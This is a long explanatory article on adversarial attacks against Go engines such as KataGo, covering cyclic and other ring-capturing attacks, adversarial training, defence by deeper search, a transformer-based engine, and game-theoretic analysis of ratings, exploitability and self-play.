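The ninth attacker had an advantage a real attacker would lack, because its predecessors had trained against each earlier defender. For a fairer test, the researchers trained two more adversaries that played only against the last defender. These adversaries were in the position of someone who has practised on a public KataGo network and then meets a hardened one.

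The atari adversary started from the early checkpoint. It is so named because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next move. It won 81 per cent of games against the last defender with 512 visits. Training it took 1,401 V100 days, just under 5 per cent of the compute used to train the defender.

The atari adversary's attack uses a shape called the bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. If the opponent plays on one of the two empty points in the gap, the owner plays on the other and connects the pairs, so players normally regard the joint as very solid. The adversary induces the victim to build a large ring that includes several bamboo joints.

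In the first sample game in *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, the victim formed joints at moves 24, 28 and 52 and had a large ring by move 102. The adversary then took over a hundred moves to surround it. At move 217 it started threatening to split the joints. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, each time filling one of the ring's own liberties. When it did so again at move 222, the adversary captured the whole ring with the next move. At move 222 the victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left in atari. Connecting a threatened joint is a good move in almost every other position, which may be why the network made the mistake.

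The stalling adversary was trained from the original cyclic adversary. After 211 more V100 days, it won 91 per cent of games against the last defender playing with 512 visits. In total, its training used 9 per cent as much compute as the defender's. It begins by passing several times, and in one game it placed its first stone at move 9. Nobody knows what the passes achieve. The move history given to KataGo's network covers only the last five moves, so the passes soon drop out of it, but an almost empty board with extra stones for one side may be unlike anything in its training games. When the victim plays White, it could pass as well and win on compensation points, but a standard KataGo setting prevents this. Switching that setting off defeats this adversary, though the researchers expect that they would then have found another.

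Against victims using 4,096 visits, the two adversaries won only 4 and 5 per cent of games. Both used 600 visits against victims with 512, but about half of an adversary's visits use its own much smaller network, so it does less computing per move than its victim. With no search at all, the gift, atari and stalling adversaries still won between 13 and 29 per cent of games against victims with 512 visits. With 64 visits, they won between 55 and 91 per cent.

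The attacks also depend on board size. The gift adversary and the ninth attacker won with their special methods on boards of 11 by 11 and larger, while the atari adversary needed a board of at least 15 by 15. On the smallest boards, KataGo plays almost perfectly and there is little room to build a trap.

### What the attacks and defences cost

The table lists the main results. Each adversary used 600 visits per move. The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary and its ancestors, as a share of the compute used to train its victim.

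| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
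| Ring positions, May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |

The conference version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* gives higher win rates in its introduction, 92 per cent for an attack on the ring-trained KataGo and 90 per cent for one on the last of the nine defenders, but does not give the victims' visits there. The 92 per cent must belong to the big adversary, because the training time given beside it, 8 per cent of the defence's, matches that run. (The adversary needed 1,448 days of fine-tuning from the original, and KataGo trained for about 18,400 days between its last network without ring positions and May 2024.) The 90 per cent belongs to the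 ninth attacker. Both figures are well above the results at 4,096 visits, so the victims must have searched less. They likely used 512 visits, the setting in the 2024 preprint for the equivalent claim, a 91 per cent win rate for the continuous adversary. These engines are already superhuman at 512 visits, but the figures at 4,096 are the right ones to compare with the original attack.

Defending against an attack that has already been found takes little computing. The researchers call it "quick and easy" on the home page of *Adversarial policies in Go*, and over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Wu's defence probably took even less computing. If games from ring positions take as much computing as any others, they account for only about 15 to 55 of the 18,400 days.

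The same researchers write in *Beyond the Board*, their summary for general readers, that new attacks took more computing to find than the attack on the undefended engine. This is true of the totals for the attacks that work against deep search, which took between 3,378 and 7,337 V100 days, compared with 2,223 for the original. But these totals include the original's 2,223 days. Someone who already had an old adversary would need only the computing for fine-tuning, which took 293 V100 days for the big adversary.

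The runs that started from the early checkpoint are a better test, because that program had never learned the cyclic attack. After 1,206 days of training, the original adversary beat the undefended engine in 94 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The atari adversary won 4 per cent after 1,401 days, and the gift adversary, after about 1,860, also failed against victims with that much search. Defended engines therefore seem harder to attack for someone who starts almost from nothing. But these are only two runs, and progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, and the researchers say the atari adversary's run could have succeeded or failed if they had continued it.

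Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. In their experiments, this is partly because the victim's network is frozen while the attacker trains. The defender never gets to respond to the final attack, even if it can learn to counter each attack with a small fraction of the compute used to train it. In practice, KataGo's developer responded within months, and the two attacks on the December 2023 network stopped working. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that update the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, which would test how much freezing the network matters.

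They also propose two ways to improve adversarial training. The first is to find attacks with less computing, so that a defender could train against hundreds of them instead of nine. The second is to help the defender learn more from each attack, possibly through latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations during training instead of relying on complete attacks. Nobody has published a test of either idea on KataGo. The second addresses the more basic problem, because the defenders already had plenty of examples of rings and still did not learn what those examples had in common.

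## Defence experiments: more search and a different architecture

Instead of training KataGo's network on attacks, an engine's owner can keep the same network and let it search longer before each move, which only takes more time. Wang and colleagues tested this defence on the 2022 KataGo network, and Tseng and colleagues tested it on the networks that had been trained on attacks. Tseng's team also built a Go engine with a different kind of network to test whether the weakness comes from the convolutional design that KataGo used.

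### Win rates at higher visit counts

The original cyclic adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues then raised the network's search to one million and ten million visits per move, and played 50 games at each setting. The adversary, still using 600 visits, won 82 per cent at one million and 72 per cent at ten million. With so few games, the true rates could plausibly be from 69 to 91 per cent at one million visits and from 58 to 84 per cent at ten million.

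A move at ten million visits takes over an hour, even on high-end consumer hardware. At that pace, KataGo's 149 moves in the game that Pelrine annotated would take more than six days. To finish their games sooner, the researchers ran the ten-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads. Searching on that many threads makes an engine weaker than searching the same number of visits on one thread, so a slower search might have lost somewhat less often.

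The adversary gains nothing from searching beyond 600 visits. Against KataGo searching ten million visits, it examined one position for every 17,000 that KataGo examined and still won most games.

The attacks on the later networks also lose strength as the victim searches more, but at very different speeds.

| Victim | Attack | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search | Victim's gain per doubling of visits (Elo) |
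|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Original cyclic | 97.3% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 40 |
| May 2023 network | Fine-tuned cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 50 |
| December 2023 network | Continuous cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 network | Big cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 40 |
| Last of nine defenders | Ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
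| Last of nine defenders | Atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 270 |
| Last of nine defenders | Stalling | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 300 |

The last column shows the change in rating gap per doubling of visits, calculated from the win rates. For example, the continuous adversary's win rate fell from 65 per cent (about 108 points ahead) at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent (about 173 points behind) at 65,536. That is a loss of about 280 points over four doublings, or 70 per doubling. These figures are rough, especially for the May 2023 network, which played only 40 games at 100,000 visits.

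In ordinary games between engines, doubling the number of visits is worth at least about 150 Elo points. An ordinary opponent that won half its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits would therefore win about 3 per cent if KataGo used 65,536. The ninth attacker's win rate fell only from 59 to 42 per cent over the same increase.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* makes the same comparison by playing each network against a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. With more search, the network soon beats the copy, but it needs a larger increase to beat the strongest cyclic adversaries. Against the atari adversary, search helps about as much as one would hope.

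### Why search corrects the error only in part

KataGo's search uses the same policy and value heads that misjudge the ring, so it can find the error only by following a line until the capture is obvious.

A small example with the search formula from the first section shows how a search can miss the saving move. Suppose that KataGo can save its ring with one move, S. The only alternative is T, which takes territory elsewhere and loses the ring. The value head thinks the ring is safe in any case, so it puts KataGo's winning chance at 0.98 after either move. The policy head gives T a probability of 0.999 and S only 0.001, because defending a safe group looks like a waste of a move. The constant α is 1, and the search lowers the assumed value of an untried move from 0.98 to 0.88. After 4,096 visits, all of them to T, the scores are:

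T: 0.98 + 0.999 × 64 / 4,096 ≈ 0.996

S: 0.88 + 0.001 × 64 / 1 ≈ 0.944

The next playout goes to T again, so an engine limited to 4,096 visits never examines S. The bonus for S grows with the square root of the total number of visits, and S gets its first visit after about 12,000.

That visit doesn't save the ring, because the value head gives the position after S the same 0.98. When two moves have equal averages, the formula divides visits between them roughly in proportion to their policy probabilities. S soon has about a dozen visits and T about 12,000. KataGo nearly always chooses the move with the most visits, so it plays T.

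S can overtake T only if the average for T falls, so playouts must follow T as far as the capture. The policy head guides those playouts too, and it gives the opponent's attacking moves low probabilities because attacking a group that looks safe seems pointless. If the capture takes three such moves, each with a probability of 0.01, about one playout in a million follows the whole line while the averages stay equal. Each further such move multiplies the necessary search by a hundred.

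More search does help in real positions, because the value head's estimate may reflect the danger before the capture, which shortens the line the search has to follow, and because the search directs more visits to a good attacking move once a few playouts find it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo judges rings better when it searches more. The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo's search grows, but this could happen even if KataGo's judgement did not improve. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if it did not search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings. To exclude these explanations, the researchers took games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, went back to its last chance to win, and gave it more search there. Pelrine chose ten such positions in which the right and wrong moves were clearly different. The researchers also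 tested six positions in which the ring was captured only three moves after the mistake.

| Visits | Ten chosen positions: winning move ranked first | Six short traps: winning move ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo solved the last of the six short traps with 2.5 million visits, but not with one million. Search on this scale is slow but feasible, and the researchers conclude that it is a useful partial defence.

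The adversary in those games was an earlier version, trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary sets its traps further ahead. The researchers took five positions from randomly chosen games in which it had beaten KataGo at one million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits to find the winning move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. At the speed given above, a billion visits would take more than four days for a single move.

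### Attacks that search finds easily

The number of moves between the victim's mistake and the resulting loss probably explains much of the difference between the attacks in the first table. In the atari adversary's sample game, the losing move came immediately before the capture, so even a modest search could find the capture. The gift attack also has a short, fixed gap. In a cyclic attack, the attacker can lengthen the gap almost without limit.

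Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks by hand support this account. He beat the December 2023 network with the gift attack when it played without search, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. According to Tseng and colleagues, the gift attack works only if the victim searches the area enough to rate the bad move highly, but not enough to find what follows. This balance is hard to strike because it depends on how attractive the moves elsewhere on the board are. In a cyclic attack, the attacker only has to hide the danger to the ring.

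Copying the continuous adversary was harder than copying the others. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In the game he won, his last threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may be why the search missed the danger. KataGo made the same losing move when the researchers gave it 4,096 visits. Copying the big adversary was easier because a larger ring is simple to aim for, and Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. One expert's attempts can't give a win rate, but they show that a person can still win with a ring attack against a search of 4,096 visits.

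Some attacks beat deep search without having trained against it. The continuous, big and ninth attackers never trained against victims with more than 1,024 visits, yet they often won at 65,536. The gift, atari and stalling adversaries trained against victims with up to 512 visits and were nearly useless at 4,096. The stalling adversary's training had started from an attacker that already beat deep search, so Tseng and colleagues could not explain the difference by starting point. They could not predict which attacks would carry over to deeper search.

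### A transformer that plays Go

Every released engine that had lost to the cyclic attack was convolutional, and the unreleased ones probably were too. David Wu attributes the weakness partly to this design. If he is right, a network that can relate distant points directly might not have the problem.

A vision transformer is such a network. Tseng and colleagues built one that pads the board to 20 by 20 points and divides it into 100 two-by-two squares. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each square with a weighted mixture of information from all the squares, using weights that depend on their contents. A single layer can therefore combine information from opposite sides of a ring. The researchers kept KataGo's input features and output heads and replaced only the layers between them. Their largest network had 16 layers and 29 million parameters, compared with 47 million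 in the 2022 network.

They trained it by self-play from random weights. They started with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 and 16 layers, first training each larger network on games that the smaller ones had played. The run took 1,247 V100 days because they used a slower number format than necessary. They estimate that it should have taken 563, about 2.6 per cent of the compute used for the 2022 network.

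Transformers seem less suited to learning Go this way. A 10-block convolutional network that the team trained for comparison learned faster than the 4-layer transformer and ended slightly stronger than the 8-layer one, which had five times as many parameters. The 16-layer transformer was also weaker than a KataGo network that used the same amount of computation per move, but for this experiment it only had to be strong enough for its losses to be surprising.

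Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record, 3,877. At 65,536 visits the estimate is 3,974. They also ran it as a bot on KGS with 65,536 visits on 64 threads, a faster but weaker setting that they rated at about 3,848. It played 1,000 ranked games, mostly against people who received handicap stones, and rose to ninth place on the server.

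With the same setting, the bot won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, has the records:

- Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, had 90 minutes and lost by 12 points. The game was close until a fight in the centre and on the left side.
- Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, won his first game by resignation. He chose the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening that had also troubled early KataGo networks, and the bot came out of it behind.
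- Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch and lost by 4 points. He had only five minutes plus overtime in each of his games.

Three games, two of them fast and one with an opening ruled out, are weak evidence of the bot's exact strength, but like the rating estimate, they show that it plays at a strong professional level. They also show an ordinary weakness in the opening, which KataGo had overcome by training on extra positions that the team did not have.

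### How the transformer lost to cyclic attacks

The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer is well below the level of the best humans at that setting, but the adversary plays at about 17 kyu and should still never beat it. In the eight sample games on the website, the adversary won four by 86.5 to 130.5 points by capturing a ring, and lost the other four, where it got almost nothing, by more than 260 points.

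The team then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer, using an estimated 409 V100 GPU-days. The new adversary won 78 per cent of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, where the transformer's estimated rating is superhuman. It had trained against opponents using no more than 2,048 visits.

The adversary usually lets the transformer control a huge centre, keeps its own stones low around the edges, and fills the board until there is little open space. In one game, the adversary had its inner group ready by move 49, and the transformer closed a ring around it only at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the inner stones, which is how a person would normally save the ring. But the adversary played back into the empty space and built a new inner group there. By move 283 the ring was beyond saving, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

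Pelrine also beat the transformer, which was playing with 65,536 visits on 64 threads. He found this attack the easiest of those he copied in that project. By move 56 he had set up a square inner group. While he closed in on the ring, he kept plenty of liberties on his own surrounding groups so that the transformer could not escape by capturing one of them late. After move 208 it could no longer save the ring, and it resigned at move 244.

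Counting the original adversary's training, the attacker used 4.7 times as much computing as it took to train the transformer. Fine-tuning alone used about three-quarters as much as the transformer's training. The result therefore shows that the same kind of blind spot exists in transformers and convolutional networks, but it is not evidence that an outsider could break a transformer with little computing, as the attacks on KataGo are for convolutional networks.

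### What the transformer experiment rules out

Convolution is not necessary for the weakness, because a network without it makes the same mistake. The fine-tuned adversary also beat the small convolutional network that the team trained for comparison, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

Both networks became vulnerable early in their training, and further training made them stronger but no safer. The convolutional network started losing to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength. *ResTNet* (T.-L. Wu, T.-R. Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still got some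 of them wrong.

The transformer doesn't seem to do better on small boards, where rings are shorter, as it should if the problem were that 16 layers are too few to work out whether a large ring is alive. The fine-tuned adversary still won on 13 by 13 boards. The researchers also built by hand a ring position that Black is winning on an 11 by 11 board. Over ten trials at 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. When they swapped a single stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7 per cent. With 2,048 visits it judged the original position correctly, giving White 6.5 per cent.

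This small test is strong evidence that the closed ring itself causes the misjudgment, since the two boards are otherwise nearly identical. It makes it unlikely that a slightly deeper transformer would fix the problem, but the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper one, or some other architecture, would.

The experiment also leaves two explanations open. Self-play may produce too few rings for any network trained this way to learn from, or networks of both kinds may find rings hard to learn even from examples. The transformer had no special ring positions in its training, so its losses fit either explanation. The nine rounds of adversarial training suggest that a shortage of examples is not the only cause. Nobody in these experiments trained a transformer on rings and then attacked it again.

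### KataGo's move to transformers

KataGo's official training moved to transformer networks in 2026, and its current networks are stronger than the convolutional ones attacked in these experiments. But their strength is poor evidence that they handle rings correctly, because each of the defended networks was also far above human level when it lost.

The 2024 experiment is only a rough guide to how the new networks would perform. Its transformer was small, trained for the equivalent of 563 V100-days, and had no ring positions in its training data. KataGo's official run had used an estimated 41,500 V100-days by May 2024 and included such positions. The change could help a great deal if transformers learn the general rule from these examples more easily than convolutional networks do. Otherwise, the new networks may only be harder to attack with rings of shapes already in their training data.

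To find out, someone would have to train a new attacker against one of the official transformers and test it at several visit counts, up to at least 65,536. Testing with the old adversaries would show little, because the May 2024 network beat an old adversary almost every time but lost most of its games to a newly fine-tuned one.

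## Theory: why self-play leaves weaknesses and when ratings fail

KataGo has a very high rating but still loses to trained attackers. This is possible because a rating measures average results, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Game theory defines both average and worst-case performance and gives conditions under which self-play removes a player's weaknesses, but KataGo's training does not meet those conditions.

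### The Elo formula

The Elo system gives every player one number, R. The probability that player A beats player B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half their games. A lead of 200 points gives a win rate of 76 per cent, and 400 points gives 91 per cent. Solving for the ratings turns a win rate p into a rating difference:

R_A − R_B = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

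A player who wins four games in five is therefore 240 points ahead, and one who wins 97 per cent is 604 points ahead.

The formula assumes that odds multiply along a chain of players. If A beats B three times in four (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C three times in four, the formula predicts that A beats C nine times in ten (odds of 9 to 1). It can't account for A handling C's style badly.

Ten players form 45 pairings, each with its own win rate. Ten ratings contain only nine independent differences, because adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change the predicted win rates. If one number per player is enough to determine the win rates, those nine differences can reproduce all 45. Otherwise some predictions will be wrong, however carefully the ratings are fitted.

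### Exploitability

Exploitability, the measure that Timbers and colleagues used, is the best average result that any opponent can get against a player π:

e(π) = max u(σ, π), over all possible players σ

Here u(σ, π) is the average result of σ against π over both colours, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1. Exploitability ranges from 0 for a perfect player to 1.

An adversary is one of many possible players σ, so its win rate w gives only a lower bound on exploitability, 2w − 1. A better attacker may exist that nobody has trained. For example, the continuous adversary won 3 per cent of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, which gives an uninformative bound of −0.94. The big adversary then won 75 per cent against the same network, so the network's exploitability is at least 0.5.

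Researchers can compute exploitability exactly for some small games. Wang and colleagues mention that others have used search to find lower bounds on exploitability for some kinds of poker, but the method relies on poker-specific knowledge.

Exploitability is also a coarse measure in Go for an engine that always plays the same move in the same position. With a half point in the compensation there are no draws, so one colour must win under perfect play. Suppose it is Black. As White, the engine loses to a perfect opponent. As Black, its exploitability is 0 if it has a winning answer to everything and 1 if it loses to at least one sequence of White moves. A program that errs in one obscure variation therefore gets the same score as a beginner who always plays the same way.

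KataGo chooses its moves partly at random, so its exploitability can lie between the two extremes. It is probably still close to 1, since no engine plays perfectly and the best possible opponent would know every mistake. Exploitability therefore hardly distinguishes one strong engine from another. The amount of computation an attacker needs to find a winning strategy is a more useful measure.

### What self-play can guarantee

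Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe self-play as repeatedly finding a player that beats the current one and making it the new current player. They point out that this assumes transitivity, because each new player is guaranteed to beat only the last one, but the method relies on it beating all the earlier ones too.

When ratings describe a game well, the assumption holds and self-play is a good way to learn. The learner's opponents have to get stronger as it does, because games against a much weaker opponent give little information. Gaining 100 rating points raises the win rate against an equal opponent from 50 to 64 per cent, but against an opponent 1,000 points weaker it raises the rate only from 99.7 to 99.8 per cent, which is hard to detect in training.

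The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the current player always plays rock, the next version will always play paper, the one after that scissors, and the third rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but every version has an exploitability of 1.

Balduzzi and colleagues give a smoother example, the disc game. Each player is a point in a disc with two coordinates, and the result of player v against player w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Each player beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. The player at the centre ties with everybody, so its exploitability is 0, while a player further out can lose by more.

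Suppose each training step moves the player in the direction that gains most against its current self. That direction is always at right angles to the line from the centre to the player, so the player circles clockwise and drifts slowly outwards. Each new version beats the last but is slightly more exploitable.

*Fictitious play*, which G. W. Brown described in 1951, avoids the circle by having the learner find, at each step, the best response to the average of all earlier versions. If a rock-paper-scissors learner starts with rock and switches whenever two moves are equally good, it then plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, and so on. After 15 rounds it has played rock 4 times, paper 5 times and scissors 6 times. The best reply to that mixture gains an average of 1/15 of a point per game, and after 30 rounds it gains 1/30. The mixture approaches one third of each move,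 which nobody can exploit.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge in this way to a Nash equilibrium. In a game with two equal sides, this is a strategy, possibly a mixture, that no opponent can beat on average. The guarantee requires the best response at every step, and it applies only to the average of all the versions. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest version on its own still always plays the same move, so anyone who knows which move it is can beat it every time.

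KataGo's training differs in both respects. The engine mainly plays its current self, and the project releases single networks, not mixtures of every network so far. Each training step moves the network towards the moves its search favoured in positions from its own games, rather than finding the best response. The cyclic attack was a far better response to the 2022 network than anything self-play had found. Self-play had little chance of finding it because the attacker and defender use the same value head. If that head rates a doomed ring as safe, the defender doesn't save it and the attacker has no reason to surround it. The adversary had its own value head, trained on games in which KataGo lost its rings.

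The theory of cycles is therefore only part of the explanation. *A-PSRO (2023)*, a paper on learning in games of this type, describes how learning by gradual improvement often stagnates in the cyclic part of real games. KataGo's training does not fit this pattern, since its networks kept getting stronger in ordinary play, and in the experiments with smaller networks the weakness appeared early and stayed. Self-play never learned the defence in the first place, because the games that would have taught it hardly ever occurred.

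The nine rounds of adversarial training failed in a similar way. Each defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost to the next one, which captured a ring in a new way. If the defender had been cycling through the same strategies, it would have lost again to attackers it had already learned to beat.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed training a population of players instead of one, with new players trained against the Nash equilibrium of the population so far. In one version, each player in that equilibrium trains only against opponents that it beats or ties with, to make the population more varied. This version did better than the alternatives on two games about dividing resources between several places, both full of cycles, and self-play's final player did worst. In one of the games, Colonel Blotto, the collection of all the players that self-play had produced did slightly better than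 two of the population methods, which again shows that the last version can be worse than the whole series. But the researchers warn that if every player has its own narrow weakness, their method will keep finding these weaknesses and produce a large population of specialists. Ring attacks on KataGo may be such a case, since a defence against one shape did not carry over to the next.

### Separating ratings from cycles

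Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that any set of results between players divides into a part that ratings can express and a part that they can't. The method takes a score φ(v, w) for each pair, which is positive if v does better and changes sign when the players swap places. One suitable score is the rating difference that corresponds to v's win rate against w.

1. Each player's rating f(v) is its average score against everyone in the pool, counting a score of 0 against itself.
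2. The rating part of a result is f(v) − f(w).
3. The cyclic part is whatever remains, φ(v, w) − (f(v) − f(w)).

In the cyclic part, every player's average is 0, so its wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. The ratings from step 1 are also the least-squares fit, meaning no other ratings have a smaller total squared error over all pairs.

Adding the scores around a loop of three players, φ(u, v) + φ(v, w) + φ(w, u), can reveal a cyclic part. If ratings alone determine the scores, the sum is (f(u) − f(v)) + (f(v) − f(w)) + (f(w) − f(u)), which cancels to 0. Any other total comes from the cyclic part. In rock-paper-scissors, the ratings are all equal and the whole game is cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues remark that few games are purely cyclic or purely determined by ratings.

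The ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool contains one player of each kind, and a second scissors player joins. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and each player's average includes a tie against itself, rock's average rises from 0 to ¼ and paper's falls from 0 to −¼. Rock now has a higher rating than paper, although paper still beats rock and nobody has changed how they play.

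A pool can also hide a cycle. If it contains only rock and paper, paper simply looks better. Balduzzi and colleagues stress that a player who seems outclassed could always be part of a cycle whose other members nobody has seen yet. Before 2022, the known results between KataGo, other engines and people gave little reason to doubt the ratings, because none of those players was like the adversary.

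### Rating KataGo, the adversary and a novice

The same method works on a pool containing KataGo, the original cyclic adversary and a novice. The adversary won about 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a rating gap of 604 points. The other two figures are illustrative assumptions: the novice also beats the adversary 97 per cent of the time, and KataGo is 1,000 points stronger than the novice.

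The differences around the loop are 604 points for the adversary over KataGo, 1,000 for KataGo over the novice, and 604 for the novice over the adversary. They add up to 2,208, but for any set of ratings they must add up to 0.

The least-squares ratings are each player's average:

- KataGo: (1,000 − 604) / 3 = 132
- Adversary: (604 − 604) / 3 = 0
- Novice: (604 − 1,000) / 3 = −132

| Pairing | Win rate in the example | Difference in points | Difference between fitted ratings | Win rate from fitted ratings |
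|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary against KataGo | 97% | 604 | −132 | 32% |
| KataGo against novice | 99.7% | 1,000 | 264 | 82% |
| Novice against adversary | 97% | 604 | −132 | 32% |

The fitted ratings place KataGo 132 points above the adversary, so KataGo should win 68 per cent of their games, but it wins 3 per cent. In every row the fitted difference is 736 points too low, which is a third of the total around the loop. This shortfall is the cyclic part. It accounts for 94 per cent of the squared differences, and the ratings account for the other 6 per cent.

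The problem remains under any assumptions in which each player beats the next, because all three rating differences are then positive and can't sum to 0. A more realistic gap between KataGo and a novice makes the prediction worse. If the gap is 3,000 points instead of 1,000, the fitted ratings put KataGo 799 points above the adversary and predict that it wins 99 per cent of their games.

Rating lists normally fit the number of games that players win, not the point differences, and this gives a different answer. If the three players in the example played equal numbers of games against each other, each would win about half of its games. The Elo ratings that match those totals put KataGo only about 6 points above the adversary and 12 above the novice. Anyone who saw only this list would conclude that the three were about equally strong and that each had about an even chance of winning any game.

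In an online discussion, Tony Wang, the novice who beat the adversary, made a similar calculation from real results. The adversary had won 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo, which it had never trained against. A player who won 3.5 per cent of games against an opponent rated 3,828, the world number one's rating at the time, would be rated about 3,245 and rank among the top 250 in the world. Wang added that ELF is stronger than any human, so the adversary's implied rating should be higher still. He and his colleagues had estimated ELF's rating at 4,395 or more, which would put the adversary at about 3,820, roughly level with the world number one.

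These figures are rough, because the adversary won only 5 of 142 games. If its true win rate were 1 per cent, the implied ratings would be about 220 points lower, which is still professional level. If KataGo's rating at 4,096 visits is around 5,000, the adversary's 97 per cent win rate against it implies a far higher rating of about 5,600. On the KGS server, where it played mostly ordinary opponents, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, and Wang won both of his games against it. Each rating follows correctly from some of the adversary's games but does not predict its results in the others.

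### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect cycles like this one to be rare at KataGo's level. It proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how many cycles exist among players of that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, widest a little further up, and narrow again towards perfect play. The researchers argue that results between weaker players depend partly on style, while results between the strongest depend mostly on skill.

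This claim covers far more players than the people and programs that play Go. A strategy here is a complete rule that fixes a move for every position, and the spinning top contains all such rules, including senseless ones and ones that try to lose. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove, by constructing the strategies, that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Each strategy has its own number and places stones only in its own half of the board. The order in which it fills its 180 points can encode a number of about 1,000 binary digits. Each player reads the other's number from the order of the stones. They look up in a shared table which of them is meant to win, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of this length.

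These strategies are very weak, because they spend the game exchanging numbers. The proof therefore shows that the wide part of the top exists, but not that the top narrows for strong players. The researchers "hypothesise" that results at that level are approximately transitive, and support this with experiments.

The prediction is that if Go players A, B and C are all near the top, and A beats B and B beats C, then A will nearly always beat C. Wang and colleagues read the claim more broadly, as implying that comparisons involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Their adversary contradicts this broader version but does not test the narrower one, because only one player in the loop is strong: KataGo beats a novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

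Czarnecki and colleagues also define an idealised version of the top that does exclude such loops. It consists of layers in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so loops can exist only inside a layer. If Go had this structure, KataGo, the novice and the adversary would all have to be in the same layer. So would everyone who loses to KataGo and beats the adversary, which includes nearly every competent human player. The layers therefore couldn't be used to tell a club player from a professional.

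The researchers acknowledge that real games do not divide so neatly, so they use a looser grouping. They find the Nash equilibrium over all the strategies and put those that appear in it into the first cluster. They then remove these, find the equilibrium of the rest, and so on. They prove that a higher cluster, playing its best mixture of strategies, never loses on average to a lower cluster playing its own best mixture. The theorem covers only whole clusters, so an individual strategy from a low cluster may still beat one from a high cluster. The adversary's wins over KataGo therefore don't contradict it.

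Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that if a training population includes a whole cluster, any new player that beats everyone in the population belongs to a higher cluster. If clusters shrink as players get stronger, a small population, or even a single opponent, may eventually be enough for further progress. They tested this by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. In most of the real games, small populations cycled through strategies, while populations above a critical size reached the best ones. No population size was enough in the disc game. The researchers say that finding the necessary size for a real game requires working through its entire game tree.

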